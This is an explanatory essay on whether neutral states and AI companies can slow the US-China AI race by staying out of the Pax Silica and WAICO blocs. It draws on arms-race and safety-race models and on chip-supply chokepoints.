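# Whether neutral states and AI companies can slow the AI arms race by refusing to join blocs

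## The two AI blocs and what it means to stay outside them

An AI arms race is a competition in which rivals build or deploy artificial intelligence faster, or with less care, because each fears that the other will get ahead. The main rivals today are the United States and China, and the companies in each that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. This fear distinguishes a race from ordinary fast progress. A company that hurries because customers will pay would do so without a foreign rival, so a third country's stance on the rivalry will not change that part of its pace. The part driven by rivalry was plain in September 2026, when President Donald Trump insisted that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Fortune, *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs*, 2026).

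Since late 2025, the United States and China have each gathered a group of states around their own AI industry. The American group, Pax Silica, deals with supply chains. The Chinese group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is based in Shanghai. Most states have joined neither, and a few want to work with both.

### Ways of not taking sides

A bloc is a group of states or firms that commit to one side's technology, security or rules and accept limits on dealing with the other side. The limits matter as much as the commitment, because a group whose members trade freely with everyone is not much of a bloc.

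Neutrality is a declared policy, and sometimes a legal status, of taking no side in a conflict or rivalry. The standard example is Switzerland, whose permanent neutrality the European powers recognised in 1815. The Hague Conventions of 1907 set out the duties of neutral states toward countries at war. A neutral state must keep those countries' troops off its territory, and if it restricts private arms exports, it must restrict them equally for both sides. These duties apply only once a war begins. No comparable body of law covers peacetime competition over chips and models, so neither rival has a specific legal duty to respect a government's declared neutrality in the AI race.

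Non-alignment is newer than neutrality and less strict. In April 1955, delegations from 29 Asian and African countries, many of them newly independent, met at Bandung in Indonesia. In September 1961, the leaders of Yugoslavia, India, Egypt, Indonesia and Ghana were among those who founded the Non-Aligned Movement at a summit in Belgrade. Its members undertook to stay out of military alliances that served the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. They kept the right to take positions on individual issues, and they used it loudly. Non-alignment in this sense means refusing standing membership in any great power's bloc, in peace or war. It does not require the impartiality that the law of neutrality demands of a state like Switzerland once fighting starts.

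Hedging means keeping working ties with both rivals so as not to depend on either. A hedging state may join both blocs. The states with the most room to hedge are often middle powers, which can influence others but cannot match the United States or China in AI. A middle power can still belong to a bloc, as Japan does to Pax Silica and Brazil does to WAICO.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica (roughly, "silicon peace") at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Of the eight other countries that attended, all but the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands signed the founding declaration, according to *Pax Silica*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster KBS World. The founders were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

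The signatories promised to secure a stable supply for the AI industry, respond together to unfair trade practices, and protect private investment from dumping and overproduction. Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reports two more promises that bear more directly on the rivalry. The signatories intend to invest jointly in "trusted" systems, from fibre-optic cables and data centres to AI models, and to protect sensitive technologies from undue access or control by "countries of concern". At the launch, the State Department spoke of reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use that reliance to apply pressure. It denied that it wanted to isolate any one country, though few observers doubt that the country in question is China.

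Indian media at first took Pax Silica for a semiconductor club whose members could enforce chokepoints, which are inputs with so few suppliers that any one supplier can delay everyone who needs them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the State Department had always presented the group as more about AI than chips.

Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, a lawyers' guide from the Philippines, concludes that the Pax Silica declaration is a statement of serious intent but does not appear to bind anyone as a treaty would. That has made joining easy, and membership has grown fast. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories by August 2026, and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard gave 26 in November. The 26 are 25 states and the European Union, for which the European Commission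 signed in June, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

The larger figure of 35 that also circulates is the number of countries that signed a separate statement on "AI opportunity" in June 2026. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported this as an expansion of the group, but ITIF lists the signatories separately from Pax Silica's members. The statement concerns wider access to AI and its faster development and deployment, and a country can sign it without joining Pax Silica.

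On 15 November 2026 an inner circle went further. Ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Its text, which Tulsa Today published in full with the State Department's note, mostly defines what the ten want to protect. One category is sensitive technology whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The other is critical infrastructure, which covers ports, power supply, communications and the data running through them. The ten also resolved to set up working groups, and five are on the table:

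- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- security and resilience

Delegates discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. These documents use the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to a footnote in the declaration, some participants take the phrase to mean simply artificial intelligence. It does not refer to superintelligence in the older sense of AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

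The ten governments have clearly committed to one side's supply chain, but limits on their dealings with the other side are harder to find. They support cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each government to write its own export controls (restrictions on selling or transferring a technology abroad), and no clause forbids business with China. Within days of the signing, The Standard reports, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister promoted AI cooperation with China in healthcare and manufacturing. The same newspaper compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but largely withdraws the comparison, because NATO rests on a mutual-defence treaty and Pax Silica on a political declaration. The State Department puts more pressure on countries to choose than the text does, saying that a trusted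 partner cannot also engage substantively in a competing initiative.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed WAICO in 2025, and for a year no country publicly committed to it. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian signers, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

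Eight more states signed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That makes 37, the figure in The Standard, but Chinese officials have since spoken of 38 founding members. The 38th may be Singapore, which at least one public list of Pax Silica's signatories describes as also a WAICO member, though its name is missing from both sets of July signers. Because of this discrepancy, any list of states outside WAICO could be wrong by one.

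China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of the 38 to approve it. It is therefore doubtful that the treaty is in force, since multilateral treaties normally need a set number of ratifications before they bind anyone, and one is rarely enough. Even so, Mchunu's self-published post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) relays a briefing at which the foreign ministry spokesman said that President Xi Jinping had announced in July that WAICO had come into being. The spokesman also said that China was now working to get it physically running. The safest reading is that WAICO exists as a political project but probably not yet as a working organisation with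 legal force.

The spokesman named practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South as WAICO's priorities, and invited more countries to join. These official descriptions mention no obligation to avoid American chips or models. WAICO is founded on a treaty that legislatures ratify, but as Beijing describes it, members give up very little. Pax Silica is closer to a bloc in its purpose, even though it has almost no legal form.

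### Who is in and who is out

The table below groups states by what they had signed as of November 2026. The WAICO list combines the names in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* with the eight later signers. Supercar Blondie is an unlikely source, but its names match Stan's regional counts exactly.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica, including the San Francisco Declaration | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
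| Pax Silica only | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Panama, Paraguay, Philippines, Portugal, Sweden; also the European Union as a body |
| Both | Kazakhstan; possibly Singapore, if it is WAICO's 38th member |
| WAICO only | Algeria, Belarus, Brazil, Brunei, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo, Cuba, Dominica, Ethiopia, Georgia, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Sudan, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Togo, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam, Zambia |
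| Neither by its own signature (examples) | Canada, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which take part in Pax Silica without signing; Egypt, Ghana, Switzerland |

About 130 of the 193 members of the United Nations have signed neither document, although 21 of them have some tie to Pax Silica through the European Union. Counting the rest as refusers would be a mistake, because many may have had no invitation, little or no AI industry, or no reason yet to decide. Membership itself can be unclear. The National lists the Netherlands as a member, but the Dutch attended the founding summit and did not sign.

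The founders of non-alignment have made different choices about the AI blocs. Indonesia, which hosted the Bandung conference, is in WAICO, and so is Serbia, whose capital hosted the 1961 summit when it was the capital of Yugoslavia. India signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which the participants call themselves "aligned partners". Egypt and Ghana appear on neither list. India did not join a military alliance by signing, and its diplomats could fairly argue that a non-binding text about supply chains leaves the 1961 pledge intact. But its signature suggests that a tradition of non-alignment is a poor guide to what a state will do when a bloc offers chips and investment instead of troops.

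### Refusing a bloc and refusing a safety agreement

Debates about AI neutrality often confuse a government's refusal to join a military or technology bloc with a refusal to join a safety agreement. A government that stays out of a bloc declines to put its minerals, data centres, bases or votes at one rival's disposal. In a safety agreement, states or developers promise to test dangerous systems, report accidents or stay below some limit, whichever side they are on.

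Two governments that both call themselves neutral can have opposite effects on the rivals' fear, depending on whether they stay out of a bloc or a safety agreement. A state that joins a bloc strengthens one rival relative to the other. Staying out may leave the other rival less afraid, or it may change nothing because another supplier steps in. A state that joins a safety agreement shrinks the territory where someone could build a dangerous system without oversight. If it stays out, the parties must worry that developers will move there, or that the state will profit by skipping precautions they have accepted, and that worry gives them a reason to race.

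Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO is a safety agreement in this sense. The San Francisco text mentions misuse of sensitive technology, but it mainly aims to keep that technology out of hostile hands, and the first of the five working groups deals with pro-innovation policies. The AI opportunity statement favours more deployment. WAICO's stated aims include governance, but Chinese officials have described no limit on what its members may build. Joining both groups would therefore not commit a state to any published safety rule, so staying out of them does not mean rejecting one.

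The nearest thing to a safety agreement is taking shape between the rivals themselves. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism in September for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, and that it was not yet working in mid-November. The two sides also planned to discuss how to share methods for testing advanced systems. Australia joined the American inner circle and agreed to talk about safety with Beijing in the same month. States can evidently align with one side on supply chains and still cooperate with the other on safety, at least at this early stage, when little is demanded of them. But if the working group on security and resilience began to set testing standards and made access to chips conditional on them, a state could no longer turn down the bloc without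 also turning down the safety rules.

Companies also choose whether to take a side and whether to accept safety measures. An AI developer may describe it as independence both when it declines a contract with one country's armed forces and when it refuses to let outsiders test its models, but only the first is a refusal to take a side, because outside testing is a safety measure.

A refusal of any kind eases the race only if it makes American or Chinese developers build or deploy AI more slowly, or more carefully, than they would have if the refuser had joined. The refuser's own gain is a poor measure of this effect. An unattached state could buy advanced chips from American firms, run free Chinese models on them and collect investment from both sides, while the laboratories in California and Hangzhou work as fast as before. They may even work faster if each government now spends more to win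 the state over. Firm proof of an effect will be rare because nobody can observe what would have happened if the refuser had joined. Some evidence would come from a rival delaying a release, accepting an inspection or dropping a demand after a refusal, with no simpler explanation at hand.

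## How one state's refusal changes the rivals' incentives to race

The security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950, is the usual explanation of why rivals arm against each other without wanting a war. A government that is unsure of its neighbour's intentions builds up its defences. The neighbour, equally unsure, sees a threat and builds up its own, which leaves both poorer and no safer even though neither planned to attack.

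Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because a data centre that trains a hospital model looks much like one that trains a model to break into a rival's networks. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors could police AI only by looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets. Whether AI favours attack or defence is unsettled. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points to Ukraine, where cheap drones have made massed armoured assault ruinously expensive, which arguably favours defence.

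The defence analyst Paul Scharre, cited in the same paper, sees AI competition as an ordinary security dilemma that fails the standard test for an arms race. AI can't be counted like warheads, and military spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending does in real arms races. The point about budgets is fair, but a race driven by fear can be funded mostly by companies, and military accounts would not show that spending.

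When a third state joins one bloc, it worsens the dilemma by giving the other rival one more reason to expect the worst. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can do. By the same reasoning, joining a bloc could frighten the other rival more than the added chips or votes warrant, and refusing could prevent that fear.

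### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, turned this action and reaction into a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

x and y are the arms of two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those arms grow. The coefficient k measures how strongly the first country reacts to the second country's arms, and l measures the reverse. Richardson's "fatigue" coefficients, a and b, measure how strongly the expense of a country's existing arms holds back further growth. The constants g and h represent grievances that would make each country arm even if the other had no arms.

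Arms stop growing when both rates are zero, at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). The two countries settle there only if ab is greater than kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, interpret that condition as economic self-restraint outweighing mutual fear. If fear outweighs restraint, each increase provokes a larger one and arms grow without limit.

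The numbers below are made up for illustration. Let x and y be the AI effort of two rivals in arbitrary units, and set a, b, g and h to 1. A swing state can join the second rival's bloc or stay out.

| Case | k (x's reaction) | l (y's reaction) | x settles at | y settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear at all | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swing state stays out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| It joins y, and x grows more afraid | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.29 | 2.14 |
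| It joins y, x grows more afraid and y feels safer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| Tense rivals, swing state stays out | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Tense rivals, it joins y | 1.0 | 0.9 | 20.00 | 19.00 |

In the basic case, if the swing state joins x, x's effort rises from 2 to about 2.29. y's effort also rises, to about 2.14, because y faces a stronger x, even though y's attitude has not changed. If the swing state stays out, their combined effort is about a tenth lower than if it joins.

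That result is fragile. If the new ally also reassures y, so that l falls to 0.4, the total is 3.95 and the race is slightly smaller than before the accession. The case for refusal therefore depends on joining frightening one rival more than it reassures the other. This is plausible for a state next door to a rival, but much less plausible for a distant state that would add little to the bloc.

In the last two rows, where the rivals already react strongly to each other, the same rise of 0.1 in x's reaction doubles x's effort. One state's refusal therefore matters most in a tense race, which is also when both sides press the state hardest to commit.

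### What the equations leave out

Richardson described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations leave out bargaining, planning and treaties, and assume that each side reacts at once. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay for intelligence work, parliamentary debate and construction, and find that a pair that would otherwise settle begins to swing up and down once the delay passes a limit. With the illustrative numbers above, their formula puts the limit at about 1.05 units of time without the accession and 1.01 with it. Slow reactions can unsettle the pair in either case, and one state's alignment barely changes the limit.

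Smith reports limited evidence that any stable pair of these equations describes real military spending. India and Pakistan came closest, from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. When two countries' spending grows exponentially, it is also hard to tell whether they are reacting to each other, to a third country, or to their own industries.

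In the table, each rival would settle at 1 without any fear, and a refusal can reduce only the part above 1. If commercial motives dominate in AI, that part may be small. The equations can at best show the direction of a refusal's effect and how that effect grows with tension. They also don't measure care, and a laboratory can keep its budget level and still race by cutting its testing short.

### Trading safety for speed

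*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the temptation to cut safety to win a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

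A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When it is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety, and disasters become rarer. The table shows the chance of disaster calculated from the model's formulas with μ = 1.

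| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

The percentages are useful for comparison but not as forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of μ. Less enmity always lowers the risk of disaster. An extra team raises the risk in every row, but it can lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that setting, with μ at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This is because the weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

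Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that the teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's progress or even their own. Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite in a volume with Brundage and others. She thinks the main danger lies in a long, murky period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Kreps is worried that miscalculation will lead to war, whereas Armstrong and colleagues are concerned about accidents caused by haste. A neutral party that told each rival how far the other had got could make war less likely but accidents more likely.

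### Three kinds of outsider

Most states that stay out of the blocs will never train a frontier AI system, so they don't count as teams in the race model, and their refusal doesn't change the number of racers. A state's refusal can still affect enmity between the rivals by not giving one a new grievance against the other. The effect is probably small for any single state, and it disappears if the rivals hardly notice the refusal.

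A state that refuses both blocs but starts its own frontier programme adds a racer, which can destabilise the race in Richardson's model. If the illustrative pair gains a third, identical rival, and each country reacts to each of the others at 0.5, every country's effort rises by one unit per period without end. Smith notes the general result that three countries can be unstable even though each pair among them is stable. *Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race*, an undergraduate thesis (Dresselhaus 2022), also finds the reverse, with some three-sided races stable where the two-sided version is not. In linear equations like Richardson's, however, a third state can steady an unstable pair only if some state arms less when another arms more, as a sheltered ally might.

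How close the newcomer comes to the frontier also matters. The 2013 model draws every team's capability from the same range, so a new team is as likely to lead as any other, which would seldom be true of a middle power's national laboratory. When all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend only on the runner-up. A sovereign AI programme two years behind the leaders would therefore cost its country money but have little effect on those precautions. A programme that reaches second place, or comes close to it, shortens the lead on which they depend.

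Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, considered a country with secret alliances with both of the others, which is close to what a hedging state attempts. In his model, that country can disarm at once and remain secure, but the other two still race each other until the weaker approaches parity, and only then do they wind down.

The hardest case is a state that would have lengthened the leader's lead by joining its bloc. Suppose that everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up must cut its own to just below s − Δ to overtake, which makes its chance of a good outcome roughly s − Δ if it wins. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the enmity between them. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity, up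 to complete safety, before the runner-up gains by overtaking.

As another illustration, suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, so the leader's safety level is 0.5. If a capable state joins the leader and raises the lead to 0.4, safety rises to 0.67. But if its joining also embitters the runner-up and raises enmity to 0.8, safety stays at 0.5. If the state instead joins the runner-up and cuts the lead to 0.2, safety falls to 0.33 even if enmity stays at 0.6. Refusing the runner-up therefore preserves the leader's margin for caution, while refusing the leader leaves a smaller margin than joining would, unless joining would raise enmity by a larger proportion than the lead.

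### The case for one strong bloc

The formula supports a serious argument against neutrality. A leader that takes precautions gives up some of its lead, and each capable state that stays outside its bloc leaves it with a smaller lead than it might have had. Two evenly matched blocs with neutral states between them would be close to the worst arrangement. Armstrong and colleagues consider merging teams the most helpful way to reduce their number, and states could do this by forming a bloc with a joint programme.

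*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states that each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the system, and how uncertain everyone is that it can be built. When the states are nearly level, both may race even though both expect the race to end badly. When one is far ahead and fears catastrophe, it may pause because it is likely to win anyway.

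In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider whether the United States could pause alone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours a worldwide halt to frontier AI. They write that a domestic pause may suffice for a while if the American lead is large enough. It would give governments time to negotiate and, because it would require a real sacrifice, show them that the United States takes the risk seriously. If the lead is small, China would have to pause too. They also grant that a single American national project would make safeguards easier to impose and limit the spread of dangerous systems. On this view, a state with chip factories or many good researchers does most for safety by joining the leader, and staying neutral leaves everyone else worse off.

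The argument holds only if the leader uses its lead to be more cautious. In the 2013 model it always does, because a team that is sure of winning has no reason to take risks. But a government that believes "whoever wins AI, wins" may prefer to extend its lead. Even if the leader pauses, the laggard may see its chance and race on. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", one of their four outcomes. Barnett and Scher likewise expect a purely domestic halt to be unstable in the long run. A strong bloc could gain time, but it would still need an agreement with its rival eventually.

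Incentives to race also depend on whether one side can win outright. Hunter found that when two countries ally against a third, arms rise only until the weaker side nears parity, and then both sides de-escalate. In the AI models, parity is the dangerous condition. The results differ because nobody ever wins outright in Hunter's model. If the first superintelligence decides the contest permanently, a close race is dangerous and a long lead is valuable. If AI spreads gradually through economies and armies, as most technologies have, there may be no point at which anyone wins, and without one, much of the case for the single bloc disappears.

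*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the expected prize for winning the race is a reason not to race. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A rival that sees the leader about to succeed would then face a threat to its survival, and would have reason to attack the leader's data centres or steal the model. The leader escapes that danger only if the rival has not noticed what is at stake, the leader can hide the project, or the rival thinks it can still win. If the rival has not noticed, there was no need to race. Hiding a project of this size is unlikely to work. The rival will think it can still win only if the contest is close, which leaves no margin for safety. The long lead that the strong bloc was supposed to provide therefore gives the other side a reason to strike.

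They also warn of two dangers that remain even if no war comes. A system powerful enough to overwhelm every army would probably have improved very quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Whoever did control it would have the same advantage over their own legislature and courts, so winning the race could end a country's democracy.

From this they conclude that the rivals are in a trust dilemma, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff once a government thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

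Whether restraint makes sense depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a government would need better than even odds that the other side was holding back before it did the same. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational because the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States does not. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts the premise that both camps share. He argues that even a very capable AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power in a first strike or provide a perfect shield against its missiles. If he is right, winning is worth less than the racers hope, and the rival has less reason to strike.

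The single-bloc argument is strong only for states that could noticeably lengthen the leader's lead, and only if the leader would use the extra time and the rival would tolerate the gap. Few states could lengthen the lead that much alone, though a coalition of middle powers, which several proposals call for, might. If a state with less influence joins, it alarms the rival further and gives the leader almost no extra time.

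### When a refuser becomes a haven

MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, describes how a state that refuses to join could undermine the agreement by becoming a haven for dangerous work. Researchers could emigrate there, and since few people can advance the frontier, a handful might be enough to matter. A member government could secretly move its own programme there. Firms in the haven would avoid compliance costs and undercut their competitors, who would then lobby against joining. A company that refuses safety rules can create a similar haven inside a member state. Monitoring even a harmless outsider costs money, and the burden is greatest for small members.

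A country's population and national income are poor guides to how much harm it can do by staying outside the agreement. The team thinks chips matter most. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the great majority of advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and two Korean companies and one American one dominate the specialized memory. A hundred states without chips could stay outside and mainly add to the cost of monitoring, as long as nobody rented them computing power from abroad. The absence of Taiwan or the Netherlands would seriously weaken the agreement. If the United States or China refused, the agreement could hardly work, because whichever of them paused would let the other catch up.

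The 10% and 20% example gives a rough test for cases between those extremes. Suppose Washington and Beijing have agreed to stop, and Washington now estimates a 3% chance that China will cheat and an 8% chance that a holdout with a large stock of chips will build superintelligence itself. The combined chance that someone builds it is about 11%. That is more than the 10% risk Washington would run by building it first, so racing looks rational again and the agreement fails. If Washington put its own risk at 30%, it could tolerate the same holdout.

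A holdout can undo an agreement when the danger it adds brings the total above the danger that members see in their own work. The less a government worries about losing control of its own systems, the smaller the holdout that can bring it back into the race. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause between the two rivals depends on the same worry, becoming stable only once both consider losing control harmful enough.

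The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a somewhat reassuring precedent, because it survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left it and built a bomb. But governments can deter a country that has a bomb from using it. If MIRI is right that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, members of an AI agreement could tolerate far less from outsiders than nuclear states have. MIRI proposes offering outsiders access to supervised computing power, denying chips to those who still refuse, and in the extreme case disabling their projects. It expects the outsiders' existing chips to wear out and lose their value. However, better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, so a state that is too small to matter when the agreement is signed may matter later.

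## Withholding inputs, alone or in a coalition

A state that controls a chokepoint can stop selling to the rivals without waiting for them to grow less afraid of each other. AI laboratories train and run their models on specialized chips called accelerators, which combine logic chips with fast memory. The factories that make the logic chips use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon. If the supply of any of these inputs stopped, a laboratory would keep the chips it already had but could not add more. To slow both rivals, a supplier would have to refuse both, withstand pressure from both, and have no competitor ready to take over the orders.

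### Who holds the chokepoints

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers of the AI supply chain with the concentration index that American antitrust agencies use. The index adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares in per cent, so a monopoly scores 10,000, and the agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Frontier models score only about 1,150, because a dozen companies share the market. The physical inputs are much more concentrated:

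| Input | Main supplier | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% |
| Most advanced logic chips | Factories in Taiwan | 92% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, South Korea | about 57% |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% |
| Gallium | China | 99% |

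The 92% figure for Taiwanese logic chips is the least reliable one here, because it comes from a 2021 estimate and TSMC has since begun production in Arizona.

The memory figure understates South Korea's position, because SK Hynix's only competitors are Samsung, which is also Korean, and the American company Micron. The market's index of 4,174 implies that Samsung and Micron share the rest about equally, so the Korean firms together supply nearly 80%. But if South Korea refused to sell to anyone, Micron would be the only supplier left, and it would presumably serve American customers first.

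Japan is strongest in materials. The two largest wafer makers are Japanese, and by most industry estimates Japanese firms make about 90% of the most advanced photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography machines print on. That figure is less certain than the shares in the table.

ASML's monopoly also depends on German suppliers. Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's EUV machines, and each mirror takes months to make and align, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The German laser maker TRUMPF and the American company Cymer helped ASML develop the light source over more than 20 years, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, and ASML bought Cymer in 2013. Germany could therefore stop EUV machine production about as surely as the Netherlands could. The United States might be able to as well,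 which weakens any Dutch threat against Washington.

A supplier cannot get the same effect by charging more. A higher input price raises the cost of the finished product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would make the chip 0.1% more expensive. Akimitsu concludes that the danger of such a chokepoint is losing the input altogether, so a state that wants to use one to slow others has to halt deliveries.

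### How long the delay lasts

Market share shows which suppliers could refuse to sell, but gives little indication of how long a refusal would hurt buyers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists other factors that matter: the cost of switching, the time needed to approve a new supplier's product, the stocks that buyers hold, and the time needed to build new capacity. As a rough calculation, a buyer that needs eight years to replace a supplier, but has two years' warning and three years of stocks, would go without for three years, because the warning and stocks cover the other five.

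China's attempt to replace ASML is the best available test. Jacobs cites a Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers finished an EUV prototype in a secret Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time of the report. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The Netherlands blocked the first sale in 2019, so substitution would take nine years by the official target and eleven by the later estimate.

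Even that may be too short. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says China is unlikely to build a machine fit for mass production within the next ten years. A Chinese start-up's light source, shown in autumn 2026, reached about 15 watts, while commercial machines need around 500. The company expects to commercialise it in three to five years, but Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Ahn also suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He has a professional interest in EUV being seen as difficult, but China's record so far supports his view.

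China found a worse substitute much sooner. Its chipmakers turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposed each wafer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. By August 2023, four years after the blocked sale, Huawei was selling a phone with a seven-nanometre chip made in China. Chinese chipmakers now use the same method to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The refusal made Chinese AI chips scarcer and more expensive but didn't stop China from making them.

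Ending maintenance of ASML's machines in China would have the quickest effect. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reports in *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) that output at Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers. A ban on new sales would do much less, because China's two big memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

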